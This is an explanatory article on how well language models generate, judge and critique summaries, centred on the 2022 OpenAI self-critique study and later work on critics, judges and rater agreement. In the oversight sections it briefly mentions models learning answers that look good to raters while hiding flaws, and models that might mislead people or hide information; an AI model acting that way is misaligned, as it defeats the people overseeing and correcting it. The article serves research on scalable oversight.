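# Critique and Discrimination Gaps in Summarization and Other Judged-Quality Tasks

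## What does it mean for a model to judge or criticise text better than it writes?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write a summary, rate it, and comment on what is wrong with it, but it may be better at one of these tasks than another. For example, it may reliably pick the better of two stories but fail to write one as good, or it may rate a summary as poor but misidentify the fault. Researchers call such differences gaps. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced most of the vocabulary for them in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), for which they trained models to summarise short texts and find fault with the summaries.

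One of their examples illustrates all of the terms. The passage is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does every job himself. Its last words identify him as Minecraft Steve, the default player character in the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarise the story's setting, and the summary describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king. The verdict is that the summary contains a flaw, and the critique reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

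Writing the summary is generation, judging whether it is flawed is discrimination, and describing the flaw is critique. In other experiments, discrimination means choosing between two answers. An answer is critiqueable if a rater finds at least one flaw in it, and a critique is valid if it names a real shortcoming. (Saunders and colleagues call validity "helpfulness", but that word is better kept for the quality of answers to users.) A verdict can be right even when the critique is invalid. If the model had answered yes and then complained that the summary leaves out the king's age, it would have flagged a flawed summary without naming the flaw.

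### The three gaps and their signs

Each gap is named by two letters that stand for two abilities, and its value is the model's performance at the second minus its performance at the first.

| Gap | Calculation | A positive value means | A negative value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | discrimination − generation | The model can improve its output by choosing among its own drafts | Its choices are worse than a random pick |
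| GC | critique − generation | Its critiques are good enough to sort better drafts from worse | Selecting drafts by its critiques makes the output worse |
| CD | discrimination − critique | The model detects flaws that its critiques do not bring out | Its critiques sort answers better than its bare verdicts |

Comparing how well a model writes with how well it judges requires a common scale, and a summary, a yes-or-no verdict and a written critique do not obviously share one. The usual solution is to have the model write several drafts, use its verdicts or critiques to pick one, and take the quality of that draft as the score for judging. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest definition of the resulting gap, which it calls the generation-verification gap. This is a later name for the GD gap when a model selects among its own outputs. Let G be the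 average quality of a single draft, and V(N) the average quality of the draft that the model ranks first among N of its own. The gap is V(N) − G, and a model has one if this is positive for some N. Drawing N drafts and keeping the top-ranked one is known as best-of-N.

For two drafts, Motwani and colleagues prove that the gap equals the average difference in quality between the drafts multiplied by how far the judge's ranking skill exceeds chance. If a model's summaries score 0.8 half the time and 0.4 the other half, their average is 0.6. Two drafts differ by 0.4 in half of all pairs, so the average difference is 0.2. If the model prefers the better draft 75% of the time, its skill is 0.25 above chance. The gap is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so choosing between two drafts raises average quality from 0.6 to 0.65.

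A gap of zero does not prove that a model judges badly, because if its drafts are all equally good, choosing among them cannot improve the result. A positive gap is also easy to achieve, since, as Saunders and colleagues point out, GD and GC gaps measured this way turn negative only when the verdicts or critiques do worse than chance. The CD gap compares two ways of choosing, so its sign is much less predictable.

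### Why judging might be easier than writing

The idea is older than the term "gap". In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated an assumption behind a research programme at the AI company DeepMind, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They left open whether "easier" means less labour, fewer insights or something closer to computational difficulty.

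In the computational version, a writer has to search an enormous number of possible texts for a good one, while a judge is given the text. Anyone with a reliable judge could in principle become a writer by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes, so the difference lies in how much searching is needed. Whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check is known as the P versus NP question, and most computer scientists believe it cannot. Motwani and colleagues argue informally that creative work widens the difference, because a story has to be new as well as good, which pushes the search away from familiar solutions.

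Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, add a reason from psychology. People recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it unprompted, and the two tasks seem to draw on partly different mechanisms. A language model can also give a verdict in a single choice between "true" and "false", while writing an answer takes a long series of choices, each of which adds to the difficulty.

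This evidence doesn't show that the advantage is universal. Saunders and colleagues note that a model that understands the flaws in its output could perhaps have avoided them. They also expect the gap to depend on the task. Computing a hash, a short scrambled fingerprint of a file, may be no harder than checking one, whereas recovering the file from its hash is very hard. Some tasks are hard both to do and to judge. Judging a plan for climate change, for example, means answering difficult economic questions, which in turn require climate predictions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes easier verification as the recurring finding, but it also cites a software study in which models were better at writing test oracles (rules for deciding whether a program's output is correct) than at identifying correct ones.

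### Why a flaw may be easier to sense than to state

Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog at a glance, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. Saunders and colleagues use this example to explain why they expect discrimination ability to exceed critique ability: a judgement may rest on statistical cues that are usually right but hard to put into words. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point: people can recognise that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to explain why, let alone write like him.

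A model's ability to critique could be better or worse than its ability to generate. It is easier to criticise a poor story plot than to write a good story, but someone may know how to smile for a photograph and have trouble explaining why another person's smile looks false. The best-of-N measure would probably miss the second case, since choosing between smiles using even clumsy remarks only has to work better than chance to produce a positive GC gap.

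A model also need not discriminate better than it critiques. Writing out a criticism can work as a form of reasoning, and a model that reasons before it answers may judge better than one that gives only a yes or no. The CD gap could therefore plausibly be positive or negative, and it has to be measured for each model and task. Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap on summaries.

### Why the gaps matter for supervision

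Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their outputs, which makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can recognise a good answer. But people struggle to spot every bug in a large program or every error in a long essay. If raters systematically miss a kind of flaw, a model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain that flaw. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving useful feedback on work that people struggle to evaluate.

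One proposed remedy is to let AI help the rater. Leike and colleagues propose that people train a model on work they can evaluate unaided, use it to help them evaluate the next model, and repeat the process with each new model. A written critique is perhaps the simplest form of help. The rater only has to check whether the fault is where the critique locates it, instead of searching the whole text.

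The CD gap becomes a safety concern when people rely on a model's critiques. Suppose the model's verdict on the Minecraft summary is "flawed", but its critique only points out a clumsy sentence. A rater who has skimmed the story and relies on the critique will fix the sentence and pass the summary. The model had the information that would have prevented this mistake, in the sense that its verdict was correct, but that information never reached the rater. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes this problem as particularly important for supervising models that might try to mislead people or hide information.

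One reason to give the rater more than a verdict is that a bare verdict is hard to check. Leike and colleagues concede that their assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where evaluating the answer can be as much work as finding it, but they argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. The verdict "flawed" only answers a yes-or-no question, but a rater can check a specific statement such as "The setting is a video game" against the story.

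A model that learns its verdicts from human labels can also learn human mistakes. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that no programmer has noticed. People labelling code as secure or insecure would all miss it, and a model trained on their labels would learn to miss it too. A critic could still point out the hole, because a person who is shown it can confirm that it is there. I think this is the best argument for working on critique even where discrimination looks excellent, though Saunders and colleagues describe the surrounding discussion as highly speculative.

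A further concern is that a model may write better than it criticises. Such a model can produce good answers but cannot always explain what is wrong with a worse one. Raters who depend on its critiques then have no grounds for marking the worse answer down, and training gradually favours answers that the critiques don't fault, whether or not they are good.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

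For some tasks, all of this is easy to measure. Saunders and colleagues had models add six-digit numbers. If a model gives 505,579 + 900,050 as 1,505,629, a short program can show that the answer is wrong and confirm the critique that the sixth digit from the right should be a 4. Code that comes with tests can be checked in a similar way, but only for the behaviour the tests cover.

No such program exists for summaries. Summarization, helpful answering and creative writing can be called judged-quality tasks, because people must judge the outputs when there is no answer key or automatic check. To score a model's verdicts on these tasks, researchers compare them with a reference label, which is a rating they treat as correct. The label may come from one rater, several raters combined or another AI model. Motwani and colleagues define their gap in terms of a quality function, which a stronger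 model, GPT-5.2, supplies in their experiments.

The label is itself somebody's opinion, though some opinions are easier to verify than others. In one example from the OpenAI research, a summary said that soldiers took away a woman's mother, and the critique said that they took her father. A reader can settle this by checking the passage. In another, the summary named the host city of a 1997 cricket tournament and the three teams, and the critique objected that it left out the winner. Two careful readers could permanently disagree about whether that omission is a flaw. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, an Alignment Forum post by a former colleague of the team, treats the example as typical and notes that it leaves the trade-off between length and detail unclear.

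Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their raters sometimes trusted the summaries too much or made mistakes, and that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. When raters want different things, it may be impossible to write an answer that satisfies them all. Every gap on a judged-quality task is therefore a difference between two scores that both depend on fallible people who disagree, and what should count as correct when they disagree is also disputed.

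### How researchers measure agreement

Since the raters' judgments are the standard, it matters how much they agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that both raters label the same way. Suppose two people each read the same 100 summaries and mark each one as flawed or sound.

| | Rater B: flawed | Rater B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: flawed | 45 | 15 | 60 |
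| Rater A: sound | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 summaries, or 80%. But two people who never read the texts would also agree fairly often. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains this with raters who toss coins, and the coins can be weighted to match how often each rater marks a summary as flawed. Rater A does so for 60% of summaries and rater B for 50%, so their coins would both land on "flawed" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and both on "sound" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance alone would therefore give 50% agreement.

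Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Saunders and colleagues report that their raters agreed about 75% of the time when comparing answers, and no more often when comparing critiques. If each option wins about half the time and ties are rare, 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.5.

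Kappa can be low even when percent agreement is high if one label dominates. If two raters each mark 90 of 100 summaries as flawed, and agree on 80 of those but never on a sound one, percent agreement is 80%. Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. The negative value reflects the raters' failure to agree on which summaries are sound, but it looks alarming beside the 80%. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of AI models as safety raters, reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures.

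Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, can be used when ratings are missing, and can take account of how far apart two ratings are. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a scale from 1 to 7, alpha can count a 6 against a 7 as a small disagreement and a 2 against a 7 as a large one, while plain kappa counts them equally. For the table above, alpha is also about 0.6. Even with two raters, simple categories and no missing data, alpha and kappa can differ slightly, because alpha estimates chance disagreement from the raters' pooled label frequencies and kappa keeps each rater's frequencies separate. The difference is small when the raters use the labels at similar rates, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes the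 two as equivalent in this case.

According to James, no cut-off for kappa is generally accepted, although popular scales label some values "moderate" and others "substantial". Low agreement may come from careless raters, vague instructions, or a text that reasonable people read differently. High agreement shows that raters are consistent, but they can still be wrong. For example, two people who had never heard of Minecraft could both pass the summary of the king's story.

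## How were the gaps measured on topic-based summaries, and what was found?

Only Saunders and colleagues seem to have measured all three gaps on summaries. They published their results in June 2022, using models that followed the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Current models are far more capable, so the results describe models of that time. The method still matters, partly because later researchers have borrowed from it and partly because the sign of a gap can depend on how one computes the scores.

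### The data and the models

In topic-based summarization, a summary covers only the aspect of a text that a question asks about. OpenAI's raters, who were contractors paid by the hour, read short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news) and wrote between one and eight questions about each. Typically, one question was about something the passage never mentions, so its correct answer was blank. The researchers asked for questions that a keyword search could not answer. They collected over 6,000 questions and human-written summaries on over 2,000 passages. Most passages were shorter than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or roughly 1,500 words. Summaries were usually two to ten sentences long.

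The raters then gave each model-written summary a rating from 1 to 7, ranked the summaries of the same topic, and listed flaws roughly in order of importance. Each critique had to make one specific point, and the rater graded it as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one below. A summary counted as critiqueable if the rater had written at least one critique, which the rules required for any rating below 7. Raters did not separately judge whether a summary was flawed, so a model trained on these labels in effect learned to predict whether a rater would find something to criticize.

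In a further round, raters saw 8 to 16 model-written critiques of a summary and marked which were valid. The final training data for topic-based summarization contained 6,235 summaries, 31,279 verdicts, 15,277 critiques and 41,724 validity judgements, along with examples of revised summaries.

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned each model (continued training an existing model on new examples) on all of these tasks at once. If one model wrote the critiques and a different one gave the verdicts, a gap between them might only show that one was the better model. With joint training, the same model does every task, so whatever it has learned about summaries is available for all of them.

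The verdict and the critique even share a format. After the passage, the question and the summary, the model writes "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether there is anything to criticise, and a critique follows a "Yes". The researchers could therefore force a critique of any summary, even a perfect one, by supplying the "Yes" themselves. For the verdict, they used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words:

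critiqueability score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A validity score works the same way, but it rates a critique rather than the summary. In one published sample, the question was about Noël Oakeshott's family, and the summary named her parents and husband and said that she had four children. The summary's critiqueability score was 0.48, close to undecided. One of the model's critiques, that the summary should name the children, had a validity score of 0.95, and a rater agreed that it was valid.

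Saunders and colleagues used five models of different capability. They ranked the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out human responses, and called this ranking model scale. Ranking them by number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) would have been unfair because their original training data differed. All five learned only by imitating human examples, whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT models of the same period were also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. The researchers list the lack of reinforcement learning in their five models as a limitation.

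### How two drafts become a score

The researchers used best-of-N, mostly with N = 2, to measure generation, discrimination and critique on one scale. The generation score, G, is the average quality of a single summary. For discrimination, D, the model writes two summaries of the same topic, and the one with the lower critiqueability score is kept. For critique, C, the model writes two summaries and one critique of each. A rater judges whether each critique is valid and, if so, how severe the flaw is. The summary with the less damaging critique is kept, and an invalid critique counts as the least damaging.

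Suppose the model writes two summaries of the story about the quiet king. One wrongly places him in a medieval kingdom, and the other correctly places him in a video game but describes the game a little vaguely. If the critic points out the wrong setting in the first and the vagueness in the second, the rater will grade the wrong setting as worse and the better summary will be selected. But if the critic points out the vagueness in the second and only a clumsy phrase in the first, the rater may grade the vagueness as worse, and the worse summary will then be selected even though both critiques were valid.

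Saunders and colleagues measured the quality of the survivors in three ways, each with human judgements as the reference label:

- the average rating on the scale from 1 to 7;
- the share of summaries in which raters found no flaw;
- the win rate against a single summary from the same model.

With the win rate, G is always 0.5 because a model's ordinary summaries win half their comparisons with one another. This makes models of different sizes easier to compare. Ratings have no fixed baseline, and a model whose summaries already average 6 out of 7 has little room to improve by choosing among them.

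The share of correct verdicts can depend on how many summaries are flawed as well as on how well the discriminator judges them. Raters found no flaw in less than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in over 30% of the best model's. A discriminator that always answered "flawed" would therefore be over 85% accurate on the weakest model's summaries and under 70% accurate on the best model's. Its accuracy would drop only because the summaries were better. Having the discriminator choose between two drafts removes this problem, because answering "flawed" to both does not help it choose.

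Accuracy also combines two skills, recognising hard questions and telling a better answer from a worse one to the same question. A discriminator could score well by predicting that any answer to a hard question will contain a flaw. Saunders and colleagues were more interested in the second skill, which the model also needs to improve its output. Another advantage of best-of-N is that it works for judges that don't give yes-or-no verdicts, such as reward models, which assign each answer a number that predicts human preference.

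### The win-rate ceiling and a worked example

Even a perfect judge cannot reach a win rate of 1 under this protocol. Let the model write N summaries, let the judge keep one, and let the baseline be a random one of the same N. With probability 1/N the baseline is the very summary that the judge kept, which makes the comparison a tie, worth half a win. In the remaining cases the baseline is one of the other N − 1 summaries, and the perfect judge's choice beats it. The ceiling is therefore:

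(N − 1)/N + (1/N) × 1/2 = 1 − 1/(2N)

The ceiling is 0.75 for N = 2 and about 0.94 for N = 8, but it depends on the baseline. Against a fresh summary from outside the pair, the better of two drafts would win only two-thirds of the time, because the fresh summary would be the best of the three a third of the time.

For an imperfect judge and N = 2, let a be the probability that the judge picks the better summary. Half the time the baseline is the kept summary, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other half of the time the kept summary wins with probability a, so the win rate is 0.25 + a/2. The table shows the win rates for a discriminator that picks the better summary 80% of the time and a critic whose critiques lead to the better one 70% of the time. These percentages are invented for illustration.

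| How the survivor is chosen | Better summary kept | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random (equivalent to G) | 50% | 0.50 |
| By critiques (C) | 70% | 0.60 |
| By verdicts (D) | 80% | 0.65 |
| By a perfect judge | 100% | 0.75 |

The GD gap is 0.15, the GC gap is 0.10 and the CD gap is 0.05. A CD gap of 0.05 means that the verdicts pick the right summary ten percentage points more often than the critiques do. The CD gap cannot exceed 0.25 on this scale unless the critiques do worse than chance.

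Real numbers are smaller still because raters sometimes call a pair equal and sometimes make mistakes. Each tie gives a perfect judge half a win instead of a whole one, so if a fifth of the pairs are ties, the ceiling falls from 0.75 to 0.70. Raters agreed on 75% of comparisons, which is what one would expect if every pair had a better member and each rater independently identified it about 85% of the time. Under that assumption, even a perfect judge would seem to be right only 85% of the time and would score about 0.68, and the CD gap in the example would shrink from 0.05 to about 0.035. Independent mistakes therefore shrink all three gaps towards zero but don't reverse them.

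Shared blind spots, like the unnoticed security hole in section 1, are more troublesome, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a critique exposes a false statement that raters almost never notice unaided, so the other summary is chosen. If the raters who supply the reference label compare the two summaries without that critique, they may prefer the one with the false statement. The choice based on the critique is then marked wrong, while a discriminator that shares the raters' mistake is marked right. Some of a positive CD gap could come from this, though nobody has measured how much. The same project did show that raters find more flaws when they see critiques, which gives the worry some empirical support.

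Ordinary rater inconsistency is easy to find in the published samples. One summary was about a story set in a world with an eighth day of the week, and the model suggested several times mentioning a group called the Transitioners. The rater accepted the critique that the answer "could mention the Transitioners" but rejected the critique that it "should" do so. The rater may have thought "should" was too strong, but that wording has little to do with whether the model had spotted the omission.

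### What the summaries showed

The GD and GC gaps were positive, so both verdicts and critiques helped the models choose better summaries than they wrote on average. This was expected, and the only exceptions the researchers report are cases where a model could not do the task at all. Both gaps may have grown slightly with model scale.

The CD gap was also positive, meaning that verdicts sorted the summaries better than critiques did, and it stayed roughly constant from the weakest model to the strongest. Saunders and colleagues plot the gap sizes but don't state them in the text, and they cautiously report finding no clear trend of critique catching up with discrimination. In its announcement, OpenAI went a little further and took the gap to indicate that the models know about problems they "can't or don't articulate".

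The gap can stay constant even while critiques improve greatly. Larger models wrote better critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault, but their ability to discriminate improved about as much. There was no particular reason to expect the gap to close, since critique would have to benefit more from scale than discrimination does. The evidence that the gap is constant is thin, and weaker than the evidence for its sign. It rests on five models with different original training data, and noisy human comparisons could easily hide a modest trend in either direction.

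The researchers also varied N, the number of drafts to choose from, to test how well each selection method works as N grows. A judge that makes occasional mistakes is more likely to give a poor draft a high score when there are eight drafts than when there are two. With verdicts, the benefit of choosing among more drafts seemed to increase slightly with model scale. Critiques were less robust. The best of four summaries chosen by critique was consistently better than the best of two, but the best of eight may have been worse than the best of four, although the data were noisy. With critiques, larger models did not benefit more from the extra drafts.

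This pattern is plausible given that each summary received only one critique. A poor summary looks good when its critique misses the main problem, and this is more likely to happen at least once as the number of summaries grows. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their critique models "do not make for robust discriminators".

### Why critiques won on addition

The sign of the CD gap was not the same everywhere. The researchers ran the experiment on four tasks for which a program could check both the answers and the critiques:

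| Task | What the model must do | What a critique must name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | Set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds | A clause that does not hold | Positive |
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Alphabetize | Sort a list of words | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
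| RACE | Answer multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

The models for these tasks were trained on 100,000 problems with correct solutions, then on 100,000 judgments of whether an answer was correct, half of them about wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the win rate can be calculated from accuracy as (1 + accuracy of the selected answers − accuracy of single answers)/2. For example, if a model adds correctly 60% of the time and 70% of the answers it selects are correct, the win rate is 0.55.

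Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps come from the way they defined C. The critic gets help that the discriminator doesn't, because a checker who knows the truth assesses each critique before it counts. In the addition task, the checker is a program. Suppose the model has written one correct and one incorrect sum and can't tell which is which. It has to criticise both, so it names the digit that seems most doubtful in each. No critique of the correct sum can be valid, so if the checker finds the critique of the incorrect sum valid, that result shows which sum to keep. Otherwise, the choice is random.

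If the model gives a valid critique of the incorrect sum with probability v, the correct sum survives with probability v + (1 − v)/2 = (1 + v)/2. A model that finds the wrong digit in 60% of incorrect sums would therefore keep the correct sum 80% of the time, even though its own verdicts might be no better than chance. It can do this because it only has to guess where the error is, and the guess is then checked.

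Even random critiques are sometimes valid on RACE. If a passage has two questions with four options each, and the model has got one of them wrong, a random critique picks the question with the wrong answer half the time and then the correct option one time in three. It is therefore valid one time in six, which raises the chance of keeping a fully correct answer over a half-wrong one from 50% to about 58%. The models did much better than this. Their critiques on RACE were close to the best possible performance, and knowing when to criticise was harder. A random guess at one failed clause in a long formula would be right less often, which may partly explain why the 3-SAT results differed.

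Scale had no uniform effect on these tasks either. The CD gap may have decreased with scale on most of them, but it increased on RACE. Each model trained on its own earlier mistakes, so models at different scales learned from different data.

The critic had the same help on summaries, where a rater threw out invalid critiques. The positive CD gap there is more striking because the critiques did worse even with this help. But the rater's check helps less on summaries than on arithmetic. A correct sum has no flaw to find, whereas raters found flaws in most summaries, even the best model's. When both summaries have flaws and the critic gives a valid critique of each, the rater still has to decide which flaw is worse, and the critic may not have named the worst one in either. Saunders and colleagues also expect the advantage from the rater's check to fade as models improve, because learning to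 recognise a valid critique should be easier than learning to write one. They add that where the check does help, it is a real benefit of keeping a person involved and not just a measurement error.

### Eight critiques instead of one

A single critique is a small sample of what a model can find wrong with a summary, so the researchers tried several versions of C that varied the number of critiques and the amount of human involvement.

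| Critiques of each summary | What decides which summary survives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | A rater's judgement of its validity and severity | The original C, below D |
| Eight, from which the model selects one by validity score | A rater's judgement of the selected critique | Better than the original |
| Eight, all visible to the rater | The most severe valid critique | Better again, but apparently still below D |
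| One | The model's validity score, with no rater | About level with the original |
| Eight | The highest of the eight validity scores, with no rater | Noisy, with no clear benefit from the extra critiques |

The versions with a rater suggest that the CD gap was partly due to bad luck in which critique the model produced. With eight attempts, it was more likely to mention the serious flaw. Yet eight critiques and a human reader still seemed to do worse than a single number from the same network, which took far less computation and no human time. I think this is the study's strongest evidence that the gap on summaries was more than a product of the scoring rule, though it doesn't remove the problem of shared blind spots.

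The versions without a rater are harder to interpret. They judge a summary by the validity score, assuming that the more confident the model is that its critique is valid, the worse the summary is. That works only if scores are comparable between summaries and valid critiques tend to be serious, and neither is guaranteed. A critique that a summary left out the names of Noël Oakeshott's children received a validity score of 0.95, but few readers would call that summary terrible. Saunders and colleagues note that a model trained to predict severity would have been more suitable, but they had not trained one.

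### Honest and misleading summaries

All of the summary results above depend on raters to judge which summary is better. Another experiment avoided this by using pairs of answers that raters had written to the same question, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The writer had planted a flaw in the misleading answer that was meant to be serious but hard to spot, so the worse answer was known in advance. The experiment tested whether the model could pick the honest one.

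Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of picking the better answer, both with their largest model. One used the critiqueability score directly. For the other, the model wrote N critiques of each answer, and they picked the answer whose highest validity score was lower. They wanted to know how well a simple form of debate might work. Debate is a proposed method of supervision in which one model answers, another attacks the answer, and a person judges the exchange. Here, the validity score replaced the person's judgment.

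With more critiques, the validity scores identified the honest answer more often, but never as often as the direct verdicts did. Their accuracy seemed to be levelling off below that of the verdicts, so even a very large number of critiques would probably not have made up the difference.

A pair of answers about a woman named Yafa shows how this can happen. The misleading one is the summary from section 1 that has soldiers taking away her mother, and the honest one correctly names her father. One of the model's critiques identified this planted error and received a validity score of 0.74. But the model also criticised the honest answer for leaving out that Yafa ran upstairs to get her father's gloves, and gave this critique a score of 0.77. If the answers had been compared on these two scores alone, the misleading one would have won. Both critiques are fair, but the first corrects the central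 fact of the story, while the second asks for an extra detail. Raters graded the error as critical and the omission as medium, a difference in severity that the validity scores did not reflect.

The researchers, too, suspect that their validity score favoured nit-picking over serious criticism. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the score than about the critiques, and since no rater read the critiques, it doesn't show that they would be useless to one. It does rule out one explanation of the summary results, that the direct verdicts did better because the reference label repeated the raters' mistakes. In this experiment the label did not come from raters' opinions, and the direct verdicts were still better.

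Another limitation is that the results may depend on the kind of mistakes in the training data. A discriminator trained on thousands of verdicts can average out flaws that raters miss through occasional carelessness, but more data will not help if raters are misled in the same way every time. In that case, judging critiques may be safer. Saunders and colleagues think carelessness is the more likely problem in their data, because raters can check a summary of a short passage in about ten minutes. On harder tasks, raters might more often be misled than careless.

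### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

As of December 2026, no later study appears to have repeated the three-way measurement on summaries, so it is unknown whether current models still judge summaries better than they criticise them by this method. Several studies cover parts of the question.

Choosing among drafts is now routine. *ModeX* (2026) studies ways to select among sampled texts, including news summaries. It uses an AI judge or a reward model to pick the best of up to 16, but does not compare this with selection by critique. Motwani and colleagues measure the equivalent of the GD gap on creative writing, also without critiques. *Critique-RL* (2025) does train a critic, which comments on a news summary, scores it from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements. Training made the scores more accurate and the revised summaries better, but the reference scores came from a reward model, so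 the results do not show whether people would have found the comments valid.

OpenAI returned to the CD gap two years later, this time on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had programmers insert subtle bugs into model-written code and trained critics to describe them. They also trained separate discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with the code. The critics often succeeded where the discriminators failed, which would not happen if discrimination limited what a critic could say. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract what a model knows, and left further study of the gap to future work.

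This complicates the earlier finding about summaries. A CD gap is an average over many texts, so a positive gap can include many cases where the critique identifies a flaw that the verdict misses. D also measures the performance of only one discriminator, and a better one might reveal a larger gap. However, the two studies differ in important ways, because the 2024 critics were trained through reinforcement learning on human ratings of their critiques, and the programmers chose bugs that an earlier critic sometimes missed.

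*ValueDCG* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea to test whether models understand human values. Four models were asked whether a text expressed a given value, such as power. They then had to explain the correct label, rewrite the text to express the opposite, and rebut another interpretation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the explanations from 1 to 5. The gap is the difference between the accuracy of the labels and the rescaled grade. Zhang and colleagues report that understanding, measured this way, declined as models got larger.

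I think that is weak evidence about the CD gap. An accuracy of 0.8 and an average grade of 0.8 have no common unit, a problem that best-of-N was designed to avoid. A more generous grader would change the gap even if the models stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues also take the absolute value of the difference, so the result doesn't show whether a model is better at labeling or explaining.

In the nearest recent work on summaries, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge model's score reflects everything the model has encoded about the text. They had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. They also trained probes, simple statistical models that predict the experts' ratings from the network's internal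 activity just before it gives its score. The probes agreed with the experts better than the scores did in seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion. For Gemma 3, agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.50 for the scores and 0.68 for the probe on coherence, and −0.42 for the scores and 0.56 for the probe on fluency. The exception was Gemma 3 on consistency, where the scores reached 0.64 and the probe 0.56.

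The comparison favours the probes somewhat. They learned from 1,280 summaries with expert ratings, while the judges had only a written description of each criterion. Some of the improvement may come from learning how these experts used the scale. For fluency, the judges had instructions to look for formatting problems. Every summary in the collection was in lower case, so the judges may have marked down text that the experts considered fine.

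In the 2022 measurement, Saunders and colleagues used a discriminator trained on tens of thousands of human verdicts, so it was more like one of these probes than like a current chatbot asked for a score. A repeat that used a chatbot's unadjusted scores for D might find a smaller or even negative CD gap, even if the critiques were no better.

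## Can a model find and repair the flaws in its own writing?

The gaps compare a model's abilities with one another, so a model can have a positive gap and still miss most of its own mistakes. A more practical test is to ask a model to find the flaws in its own text and then revise it. Saunders and colleagues tried both steps with their summarization models.

### Better critics and harder targets

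The larger the model, the more often raters judged its critiques of its own summaries valid. This was true both for all summaries and for only those in which raters had found a flaw. The trend held even though larger models' summaries should be harder to critique: raters found flaws in the largest models' summaries about 20% less often than in the smallest models', and the remaining flaws may be subtler.

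To separate the two effects, the researchers had models of each size criticise summaries by models of each size. For each pairing, they measured how often the critic produced a valid critique of a summary in which raters had found a flaw. Larger critics did better on any given writer's summaries, while larger writers' summaries were harder for any given critic to criticise. When models criticised their own summaries, larger models produced valid critiques more often, so critics improved faster with size than the summaries became harder to fault.

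The training data may have exaggerated this. Most of the human critiques in it were about summaries by fairly capable models, so every critic had more practice with the mistakes of large models than with those of small ones. A small model therefore had less practice with the kinds of mistakes it made itself. Saunders and colleagues believe that this effect was minimal, and the grid partly supports them. If familiarity were the main factor, large models' summaries should have been easier to criticise, but they were harder. The researchers see no strong reason to consider the trend fundamental, and they do not know whether it would last if both writer and critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

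Even the best model's critiques were valid substantially less often than human critiques. A valid critique can also be trivial, so the share of valid critiques does not show whether acting on them would improve a summary.

### Does a critique improve the revision?

In the Minecraft example, the critique says that the summary should mention the video game. The revised summary places the story in "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft" and leaves almost everything else alone. To find out whether critiques help in general, Saunders and colleagues compared three ways for a model to improve on its first summary:

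- Revision with a critique: the model writes one or more critiques, picks the one with the highest validity score, and revises accordingly.
- Direct revision: the model sees only the summary and writes a better one.
- Best-of-8: the model ignores the first summary, writes eight new ones, and keeps the one with the lowest critiqueability score.

A model that must revise a perfect summary can only make it worse, so the researchers let the model keep the original if the model's critiqueability score favoured the original. Small models were exceptionally bad at revising from critiques without this option. When models had the option, revision made little or no difference to small models' summaries, while large models' revisions were clearly better than the originals.

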